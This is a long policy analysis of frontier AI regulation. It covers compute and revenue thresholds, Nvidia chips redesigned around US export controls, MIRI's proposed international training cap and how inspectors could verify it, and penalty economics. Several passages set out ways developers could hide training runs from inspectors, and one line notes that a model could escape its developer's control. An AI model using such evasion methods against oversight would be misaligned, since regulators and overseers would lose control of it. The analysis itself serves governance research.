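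For example, a developer might spend $300 million a year on building models and $3 billion a year on running them for customers. Over 36 months, its development spending would come to $900 million, so it wouldn't count as a "large" developer, even though it had spent nearly $10 billion in total. If it replaced some training with inference, it would fall further below the threshold. Casper and colleagues expect developers to exploit narrow definitions like this one. Companies that use one pool of chips for everything, as Anthropic does, would also have to decide how to divide the cost between building models and running them.

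Congress could fix this by counting all spending on AI compute. The 10^26 test would still exclude ordinary businesses that spend heavily on AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has the same gap as the bill, since it counts only activity intended to develop or train models. They mention compute spending as an alternative trigger, and it seems the better choice for a law meant to be neutral between stages.

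Revenue reflects inference indirectly, because customers pay to use models. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm a16z favours revenue thresholds as a way to exempt small developers. The firm invests in start-ups that would benefit. Like SB 53's revenue test, such a threshold would also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

### Affiliates, small firms and states

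A company could try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work between subsidiaries. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act adds up the revenue and spending of affiliates. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is under such control or common control. Read literally, this includes a subsidiary's subsidiary but not a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well overlook the drafting error, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt. Partnerships without common control are a more lasting problem. If one company pays for the chips and another trains the model, each could stay below $1 billion.

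Small firms can also build capable models, especially by distilling larger ones. The Center for Data Innovation objects that fixed definitions of a frontier model can subject equally capable models to different rules. A company threshold makes this more likely, because it could cover a large developer's model and exempt an identical one trained by a start-up.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept some of this. They want a system that relies mainly on company rules but keeps rules on models and uses, and they argue that regulators with few technical staff should concentrate on the largest developers. That is a good reply if the purpose is early warning of new abilities, which are likely to appear first at the richest companies. For dangerous abilities that already exist and become cheaper every year, regulators would also need to test small developers' models.

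Company rules are hardest to apply to governments. A foreign military laboratory has no revenue and won't file reports with the US government. A domestic company rule covers foreign firms only to the extent that they do business in the country, and it doesn't cover a model that a foreign developer trains and uses at home. Domestic rules on training and release have much the same limits. A government that wants to limit what developers do abroad has more influence over the hardware they need than over the developers themselves.

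A government could leave direct supervision of developers to a self-regulatory body. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with an agency supervising it and courts hearing appeals. The body would still have to choose whether to define a frontier developer by compute, spending or revenue.

### Nvidia's redesigned chips

US limits on AI chip exports to China provide the clearest real example of a producer responding to a cap on a measured quantity. Caputo notes that these controls, like domestic compute thresholds, rest on the importance of large-scale training.

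The Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. In 2023 it did the same with the newer H100, cutting its rate from 900 to 400 and calling the result the H800.

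The slower connections mainly affected training, because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging updates during a large run. They mattered much less for inference on a model that fit on one or a few chips. Even the effect on training was limited. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to communication. It would have needed some units for communication on unrestricted chips as well.

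In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on data exchange and instead limited arithmetic speed and the speed score divided by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. It had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its own memory, and the H20's bandwidth was about 19% higher than the H100's (4 terabytes per second against 3.35).

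Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a chip reads the model's parameters for every token it generates. For a 40-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, the H20 must read 40 gigabytes to generate one token for one user, which takes 10 milliseconds. The H100 takes 12. The arithmetic takes well under a millisecond on both. Training needs far more arithmetic for each read, so a training run limited by arithmetic would take nearly seven times as long on H20s as on the same number of H100s.

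A busy service with short conversations would still do better with H100s, because a chip can serve many users with each read of the parameters until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. By the same simple calculation, this happens at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. Long reasoning favours the H20 more, since the chip must also reread each user's earlier text. The H20 could also help with reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time writing attempts at tasks.

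| US measure | What it limited | What Nvidia could sell | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed combined with data exchange between chips | A800 and H800 | Slightly harder training; little effect on inference |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, and speed per unit of area | H20 | Much slower training; strong inference |
| April 2025 | The H20, and chips matching its memory or connection bandwidth | Nothing comparable without a licence | Restricted supply for both |
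| January 2026 | Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, as ceilings for case-by-case review | H200, with a licence | Relief for both, especially training |

The April 2025 measure was the first in this series to address the H20's main strength, but the government agreed to license H20 sales again that summer. The January 2026 rule loosened the controls further. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200, subject to outside testing in the United States and checks on customers. The H200 has almost seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20 but only about a fifth more memory bandwidth. The change therefore helped Chinese developers that could already buy H20s more with training than with inference.

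### From selling chips to renting them out

A Chinese company could also use chips outside China. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that a licence requirement dating from 2023 depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, not where it receives the chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the government had made this unclear by withdrawing a January 2025 rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes that rule as covering both the most advanced models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them. Quartz (2026) reports that the May guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

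The guidance covers buyers, but not a Chinese developer that rents time in a Malaysian company's data centre. The January 2026 rule had begun to address this for the chips it covered. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says that exporters must list the intended remote users from China and several other countries, and verify limits on remote access and on transfers of model weights. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 to close the rental route more generally.

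Controls on who may use the chips avoid the weakness that the H20 exposed. If a data centre operator can't rent chips to a Chinese company, it doesn't matter whether the chips are better at training or inference. Enforcement then depends on the operator knowing who its customers are, but identity is easier to verify than the purpose of a computation. Heim and colleagues think providers can identify the few customers who rent enough hardware for frontier work, though they recommend the deeper checks that banks use for high-risk clients, since a determined customer could hide behind another company.

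### From chips to caps on models

A developer facing a cap on training compute would have much the same incentives as Nvidia. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the developer would probably train to just below it, then spend more on whatever the cap left out, such as better data, distillation or inference. The chip limits did restrain the quantity they measured, since the H20 was a poor training chip. A training cap could likewise keep training runs small but do less to limit what the finished models could do.

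The comparison doesn't show how far developers would get in working around a cap. Nvidia could give the H20 slow arithmetic and fast memory because the two are largely separate parts of the design. A developer that replaces training with inference pays for extra computing on every answer, and the gains eventually level off. Nvidia could also keep selling its best chips in other countries, whereas a domestic cap on models would affect a developer's whole business. The developer would therefore have more reason to look for a way around the cap, but fewer cheap ways to do it.

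Regulators should also expect to correct their first choice of measure, and delay can make the correction less effective. The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China, and another 18 months to restrict the H20. Chips that Nvidia had already shipped stayed in Chinese data centres. Similarly, a late correction to a cap on models would not recall weights that developers had already published.

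## Caps on training runs and how they would be checked

A cap on training has to apply before a run starts, because once a model is trained, the company's staff can copy its weights, and an order to delete them affects only the copies the regulator knows about. A missed reporting deadline only delays the regulator, since the company can still file the report. A cap also has to catch almost every run above the limit. A reporting rule that covers 19 of 20 large runs still gives the regulator most of the information it needs, but if a cap stops only 19 of 20, the remaining run may produce the model the cap was meant to prevent.

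Proposals for a worldwide cap date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's later proposal is detailed enough to work through with numbers.

### MIRI's three thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

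The highest threshold is slightly below the compute developers used for strong models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the threshold below the level at which they expected danger, to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

The lowest threshold is meant to be high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. Testing these mid-sized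 models would show the coalition how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute can now be.

The post-training limit is for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many with published weights that no government could recall. If the 10^24 limit were the only one, a developer could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and train it with almost 10^24 more. The agreement therefore treats any further training of an older model as post-training.

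The table applies the thresholds to the earlier examples. The times are for 16 Nvidia H100s, the largest cluster the agreement would leave unmonitored, and are based on the proposal's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Work | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any run at the monitoring threshold | 10^22 | 7 days | No approval needed up to this size |
| Post-training an existing model, at the limit | 10^23 | 73 days | Approval needed; prohibited above this size |
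| Training a 40-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10^23 | 1.9 years | Approval needed |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing 100-billion-parameter model, 5 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^24 | 10 years | Prohibited |
| Training the 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 12 years | Prohibited |
| Generating 30 trillion tokens with an existing copy of it | 6 × 10^24 | Not comparable | Allowed on monitored chips |

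The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is the hardest to enforce. Someone who owned sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could pass it in under eleven weeks without using a monitored site. Passing 10^24 FLOP on the same chips would take two years.

The definitions also set the limits per run, and they don't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. If they don't, a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each could add nearly 10^24 FLOP to an existing model without any declaration. Adding up all training on the same weights, as the EU does for work by one provider, would close this gap. The draft is stricter about number formats. It counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by switching formats.

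### Existing models, and thresholds that have to fall

Owners could keep running existing models, and the 10^24 cap would not count that computation, because running a model doesn't change its parameters. MIRI's own study of inference found that some of this computation could make up for smaller training runs.

Scher and colleagues accepted this because it wasn't obvious that running the models of August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer. They also acknowledged that once a model capable of causing a catastrophe exists, governments have to control inference as well as training. The same applies to a model that can substantially automate AI research. Their framework mainly addresses training.

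That reasoning is much weaker at the end of 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Under the cap, Anthropic could keep running the models that are producing this speed-up.

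The agreement separately restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, presumably including research done by an AI. But Scher and colleagues would check compliance largely by interviewing researchers, watching where they work and protecting whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. These checks would be much less useful if copies of a model did the research.

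Without a successful research ban, the thresholds would have to fall every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would, in a little over four years, take 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts.

The technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members would be the United States and China, and either could veto the change. If they disagreed, the threshold would go back up. A schedule of automatic reductions that stopped only if both members agreed would be a better default.

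### A ban based on what a model can do

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, prohibits systems by capability, an approach MIRI thought impractical. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

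The sponsors have also described it more broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The difference matters because existing models already match people at many tasks.

But the bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" characteristics and, according to Reason, bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Deployment explicitly includes internal deployment, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by keeping its model in-house. The bill covers more stages of a model's life than any other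 rule or proposal described so far.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. That reading of the text is sound. When they announced the bill, its sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Whether the objection counts against the bill depends on one's view of those models, since the sponsors want to stop the kind of development that produced them. But a ban on possession could also reach a hospital or bank that had downloaded a capable model for ordinary work, which is not necessary to prevent superintelligence.

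A more basic problem with a capability ban is timing. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model knows before it starts that the run would be illegal under MIRI's cap, but it would have to train and test the model to find out whether it had broken the Act. The result might also depend on the tests, because a model that fails a hacking task with a short reasoning budget may succeed with a long one.

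The bill's second measure addresses this: it would pause development of the most advanced systems. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Like a compute cap, the pause would apply before a model is built, whereas approval would come afterward. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would also monitor frontier systems at every stage, which might let it intervene sooner.

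Donald Trump opposes restraint of this kind and told the UN General Assembly that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Casar has since suggested that the new Congress prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. The full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A separate ban would need a definition, and a useful one would have to distinguish an engineer who asks a model to fix a training script from a thousand agents running experiments on their own.

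### Trading allowances for inference

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would cap only inference for consumers, whereas MIRI would cap training. Bornstein and Bedi think a cap that included development would be harsh and would damage research. They want to reduce emissions and help small companies and academics compete, and they mention safety mostly as a side benefit.

A governing body would give each large company a free yearly allowance, based on how much computation the company already performs and on a benchmark for power used per operation. Companies that need less than their allowance could sell the rest or save it for later years. Because the allowance is in units of power, a company that halves its power per FLOP can run twice as many FLOP on the same allowance.

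Their model assumes that a company gains from using more FLOP, x, because its model's loss falls in proportion to 1/x^k. Each FLOP costs a. Without the scheme, the company does best by using

x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

If it can buy or sell allowances at a price b per FLOP, every FLOP it uses also costs it b, either in purchases or in lost sales. The best amount becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and both a and b set at 0.01, computation use falls from 10 units to about 7.1. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that companies in the scheme provably use less computation.

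But the size of the allowance doesn't appear in the second formula. A company that receives 10 units uses 7.1 and sells 2.9, while one that receives 5 also uses 7.1 and buys 2.1. The whole reduction comes from the price, which the model takes as given. If every company received 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none would want to buy, so the price would fall towards zero and use would return to 10. The scheme would reduce computation only if the authority issued fewer allowances in total than companies wanted. Basing allowances on past use makes that harder while demand is growing.

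The scheme would also push developers away from inference. They could train a smaller model for longer so that it cost less to serve, as many already do, or use more of their chips in-house, where the allowances don't apply. MIRI's cap would push them toward inference. Both schemes depend on someone being able to tell training from inference, and under either one a company would gain by mislabeling its computing work.

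### Telling training from inference

Permitted inference can use far more compute than a prohibited training run. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day and that an average prompt uses roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP, for a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day. A company of that size could reach MIRI's cap in fifty days by diverting 1% of this capacity to a secret training run.

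Traffic between chips is one of the clearest signs of training. If 1,000 H100s train the 100-billion-parameter model in steps of 4 million tokens at 40% of peak speed, the arithmetic for each step takes about six seconds. Each copy of the model must then share its updates with the others, which come to at least 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Servers that answer customers send one another far less data, because the text of an answer is only a few kilobytes.

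Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the links between servers instead of monitoring them. At 25 gigabits per second, sending 200 gigabytes would take 64 seconds, and the training run would spend over 90% of its time waiting. Links within a server could stay fast, since a large model may need several chips to produce one answer. Scher and colleagues note that this limit works with the training algorithms of 2025. But a developer that shared updates only once every hundred steps would compute for ten minutes and then wait for one. This is partly why the agreement would restrict research on training across scattered sites.

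Power use is a weaker signal. In a training run, thousands of chips tend to work and pause together, whereas demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' daily routines. But processing documents in bulk overnight also produces a steady load, and an operator could add pointless work to smooth out a suspicious pattern. Inspectors could use power readings to decide where to look, and could rely on them more when confirming that idle chips are off.

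Saved weights provide evidence that is harder to dispute. Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so a digital fingerprint of them taken in the morning should match one taken at night. For an approved training run, the operator can save copies of the weights at intervals. Inspectors then rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy, using the declared code and data, and check that the result matches the next copy, allowing for small rounding differences.

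Inspectors can check declared inference in the same way, by rerunning a sample of requests on the declared model. If 1% of the declared batches are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks take almost no compute compared with the original work, but they show only that the declared work took place. To rule out undeclared work, inspectors have to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. Chips serving customers often use only part of their arithmetic capacity, so even an honest operator's accounts would contain a large gap.

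Inspectors would also need access to customers' requests and to model weights worth billions of dollars. Under the agreement, they couldn't remove data from a training site, and sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. These limits make the agreement easier to sign, but inspection would be lightest at the sites whose operators have the most to hide.

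There is little evidence that any of this works against a determined cheat. The workload-recognition tests that Heim and colleagues described were easier than catching an operator who disguises a training run. Scher and colleagues call verification research "nascent". They adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop controls inside the chips that could resist a capable state, and expect retrofitting old chips to take another year or two. Until then, they would rely on inspectors at the site and on switching off chips when the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were being used for.

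### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning weakens most of these signs because much of it is inference. In the method described earlier, running the model takes 4N of the 10N FLOP per token. That share rises if the developer generates many attempts and learns from only a few. With ten attempts for each one kept, generation takes 20N for every 6N of updates, so more than three-quarters of the computation is text generation.

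A developer can also put the two parts on separate machines. One cluster generates attempts, and a smaller one trains on them and sends back new weights. Sending the weights of the 100-billion-parameter model once an hour averages about 0.4 gigabits per second, under 2% of the capacity of the limited link in the example. An inspector who watched only the links would probably take the larger cluster for a chatbot service, but checking the weights would reveal that they changed every hour.

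Even that check fails if the model's weights stay fixed while it writes its attempts. A company could have an approved model produce a trillion tokens of worked solutions over several months, then use the best solutions to train another model at a different site. The first stage would differ from customer traffic only in who received the answers.

MIRI's definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. It probably covers the attempts a model generates as well as the updates to its weights, although the definition isn't explicit on this point. The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP allows 100 billion tokens of reinforcement learning on the 100-billion-parameter model if everything counts, and about 167 billion if only the updates do. An inspector can measure the updates, but counting the attempts requires knowing what the developer will do with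 the generated text. Counting only the updates, with a lower limit, might be easier to enforce.

### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably feasible to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

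At the assumed training speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in 12 days and train the 100-billion-parameter model in 70. A hundred could reach the cap in four months. The checks therefore couldn't rule out every violation. But a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size implied by the cost of Grok 4, would take 1,000 chips 16 years. As long as algorithms didn't improve much, the checks would be much better at preventing a secret frontier model than at enforcing the exact cap.

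### What happens when the cap ends

Another possible drawback of a training cap that doesn't limit chip production is that chips accumulate while the cap lasts, and developers can use them all at once when it ends.

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP for five years, when the largest run so far has used 5 × 10^26. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, there will be about 119 times as much when the cap ends. A developer using the same share of it as before could then train with 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 60,000 times the cap. If training runs instead grew fourfold a year, as they did up to 2024, that increase would take almost eight years, and safety researchers could study each generation of models along the way. If developers made the jump as soon as the cap ended, researchers might see none of the generations in between.

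The cap could also end without agreement. A country that withdrew with 100,000 H100s could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months, again on MIRI's assumptions, so other governments would have about two months to respond.

A cap would reduce demand for training clusters, since nobody needs a giant one for runs of 10^24 FLOP, but customers would still need chips to run existing models, which the agreement permits. It would be better to limit the chips too. Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could restrict yearly production so that companies could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build up a stockpile. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra warning time wasn't clearly worth losing the use of current AI.

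Governments could also lift a cap gradually. If they raised it tenfold at a time, with a year of testing after each step, it would take five years to go from 10^24 to 6 × 10^28. This would restore the intermediate generations of models, but only if the cap ended in an orderly way, not if a country simply withdrew.

Someone can also accept the jump and still favour the cap, because without it the chips would accumulate anyway and developers would train larger models sooner. The disagreement is then about whether researchers would learn more about safety from five extra years with existing models or from studying stronger ones as they appeared. MIRI would lift the restrictions only after alignment research had a record of success over years. That would be hard to show without stronger models, though the draft allows exceptions above the cap for safety evaluations.

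The objection has more force against a pause in one country. The pause in September's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end when the new department had written its rules, and American companies might keep building data centres in the meantime. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in March, would address this by halting construction of new data centres until Congress legislated to protect the public from the dangers of AI. But the September bill might count as that legislation, in which case construction would resume just as the pause began.

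### Capping total compute or release instead

A cap on all the compute a company uses would remove the need to distinguish training from inference. It would also stop developers from replacing one with the other.

A yearly cap on a company's total compute is hard to set because no single limit would both prevent a frontier training run and leave enough compute to serve customers. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent any training run larger than that, but on Bornstein and Bedi's figures it would allow OpenAI only half a day of customer traffic. A limit high enough for a full year of that traffic, about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, would let the company stop serving customers and use all of it on one frontier run. A total cap is better suited to slowing the growth of computing capacity, and a moratorium on data centres is a crude version of one.

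| What the law caps | The 100-billion-parameter model, with a cap set to stop it | Main way round | What inspectors need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Illegal to train | Heavier inference, distillation, better algorithms | Where the chips are and what they are doing |
| Total compute per company | Illegal to train, and hardly any model could serve the public | Splitting work between companies | Where the chips are and who controls them |
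| Release | Legal to train and use in-house | Keeping the model in-house | Whether outsiders have access |

A ban on release would be the easiest to check and would protect the public from misuse by customers. It would do very little about the dangers that motivate MIRI's agreement, since a model could escape its developer's control or design its own successor without being released. It also has a version of the accumulation problem, because the developer could keep training stronger models during the ban, and the public would then get several generations of progress at once when it ended.

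## Penalties that fall at a later stage than the breach

Release is easier to check than training, so a government may prefer to penalize developers at release and hope that they take the penalty into account before they train. This can work only if developers expect the penalty before training and have no profitable way to use the model without incurring it.

### Preventing the act, punishing it, or punishing the harm

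In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, describes three points at which a state can intervene. It can prevent an act, for example by fencing off a reservoir. It can punish the act whether or not harm results, for example by fining a hotel for having no sprinklers. Or it can wait until harm occurs and make the person responsible pay. For AI, these would mean stopping an illegal training run, fining the developer for it, or making the developer pay for damage the model later causes.

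In Shavell's example, an act is worth 50 to a person and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the person shouldn't do it. If the state punishes only the harm, the person has a 10% chance of losing whatever they own, which deters them only if they own at least 500. If the state always fines the act itself, the fine can deter anyone who owns at least 50. The gap widens when harms are rarer and larger. With a 1% chance of harm of 10,000, punishing the harm deters only people who own at least 5,000, while a fine on the act can still deter anyone who owns 50.

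A firm cannot lose more than its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because its own loss would stop at $100 million. Such a firm may also spend too little on safety. A start-up that can afford a frontier training run could be in the same position.

The same paper shows that a firm unable to pay for all the damage it might cause takes more care if doing so frees it from liability altogether. Suppose a developer has $1 billion, its model has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a $60 million precaution would halve that chance, reducing expected damage by $500 million. If the developer is liable for any damage, the precaution cuts its own expected loss from $100 million to $50 million, which is less than the precaution costs. If the developer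 is liable only when it skips the precaution, taking the precaution saves it the full $100 million, more than enough to justify the cost.

Lawmakers could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful if insurers can't. Insurers would struggle to judge a secretive AI laboratory's precautions.

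Waiting for harm has advantages too. A government that can't tell which acts are dangerous learns a lot from seeing which ones cause harm, and waiting leaves it fewer cases to handle. Shavell guesses that punishing every act that might lead to an ordinary accident would multiply the number of cases by a thousand or more. Caseload matters less for frontier AI, where Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a few dozen large new models a year. A bigger obstacle to acting earlier is that a government can learn before training how large a run will be, but not what the model will be able to do.

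### A model of the decision to train

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer can release a model or keep it for internal use, and it trains the model only if the better of these options is worth more than training costs:

larger of (R − r) and (U − u) > C + t

R is the value of release, U the value of internal use and C the cost of training. The expected penalties on release, internal use and training are r, u and t. Each is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, as the developer sees it before training.

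In the table, release is worth $2 billion, internal use $800 million, and training costs $500 million. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Expected penalties | Release, after penalty | Internal use, after penalty | Training, with penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 800 | 500 | Trains and releases |
| 1,000 on release | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | Trains and releases |
| 1,600 on release | 400 | 800 | 500 | Trains and keeps the model in-house |
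| 10,000 on release | −8,000 | 800 | 500 | Trains and keeps the model in-house |
| 1,600 on release, 400 on internal use | 400 | 400 | 500 | Does not train |
| 1,600 on training | 2,000 | 800 | 2,100 | Does not train |

In this example, a release penalty alone never prevents training, however large it is, because internal use is worth more than the training run costs. A regulator who looked only at releases might think the $10 billion penalty had worked, since nobody would have to pay it.

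Penalties deter less if they are announced after training. Suppose the government announces the penalties in the fifth row a week after training ends. The developer has already spent the $500 million and can't get it back. Releasing the model or using it internally would still bring in $400 million after expected penalties, so the developer goes ahead. To stop a developer before training, expected penalties have to exceed $1.5 billion on release and $300 million on internal use. After training, those thresholds rise by the $500 million already spent, to $2 billion and $800 million.

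Developers also discount penalties that they may escape. Under the standard formula, according to FindLaw, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, the expected penalty on training has to reach $1.5 billion to deter the developer on its own. If the government has a 25% chance of discovering a secret run, the fine must be $6 billion. A developer with $3 billion can't pay that, so its expected loss is at most $750 million.

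A penalty that depends on test results deters training even less. Suppose the government blocks the release of models that fail a safety test, and a developer thinks its model has a 20% chance of failing. If the model would be worth $2 billion released and $800 million used only internally, its expected value before training is 0.8 × $2 billion + 0.2 × $800 million, or $1.76 billion. Even if a failed model were worth nothing, the developer would spend the $500 million needed for training unless it thought failure more than 75% likely. Blocking dangerous releases may well be worthwhile, but policymakers shouldn't expect it to limit training.

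### Fines and the companies that would pay them

The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation for failures such as releasing a model without its report, and counts each day as a separate violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a full year would cost the company about two days' revenue.

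The fine can still enforce reporting duties. As Shavell notes, a fine of just over $1,000 is enough to make a firm install fire extinguishers that cost $1,000. Filing a report costs far less than a fine of $1 million a day, so a developer gains nothing by not filing, unless the report's contents would drive customers away. The same fine couldn't enforce a ban on a model that earned tens of millions of dollars a day.

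The bill's smallest fine is the one that applies most directly to training. A large developer that does not register may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, and the penalty is $10,000 a day, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every five seconds. But the Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce anything in the section that contains the registration and reporting duties. A court could presumably order an unregistered developer to stop training until it registered, which would matter much more than the fine.

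Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion every quarter for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, or more than five years of FRONTIER Act fines at $1 million a day.

When a company is growing this fast, though, its revenue in the preceding year is a poor guide to its current revenue. Fortune puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025 at $1.4 billion. If Anthropic had earned that much every quarter, the maximum fine would be about $170 million, less than one day's revenue in late 2026. A laboratory that sold nothing could be fined at most €15 million, a few per cent of the cost of a large training run.

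Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also ties penalties to global annual revenue and would raise them for repeated violations. That would make a long-running breach harder to treat as a routine expense. A revenue-based penalty wouldn't help with a laboratory that has no revenue, so a percentage of development spending would be a better base in that case.

S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The fine appears to cover developers that refuse to hand over code, data or weights on request, as well as those that deploy a model without complying. If so, it could apply to a model used only in-house, which the bill's ban on deployment doesn't cover. A fixed minimum makes the penalty easier to predict before training, because a court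 can't reduce it to a token sum. However, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, so developers planning long projects might expect it to end before their projects do.

### Raising the penalty or moving the threshold

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when raising the penalty changes a developer's release decision and when changing the threshold does. The threshold is a level of openness, not of compute. In their setup, a developer chooses how open to make its model, from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open). If it stays below the threshold for "open source", it bears a regulatory cost, which the paper treats as a penalty. A second company then fine-tunes the model, and the two share the revenue.

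Opening the model costs the developer licensing income but improves its reputation and shifts running costs to others. The developer is indifferent between closing the model and just meeting the threshold when the penalty is

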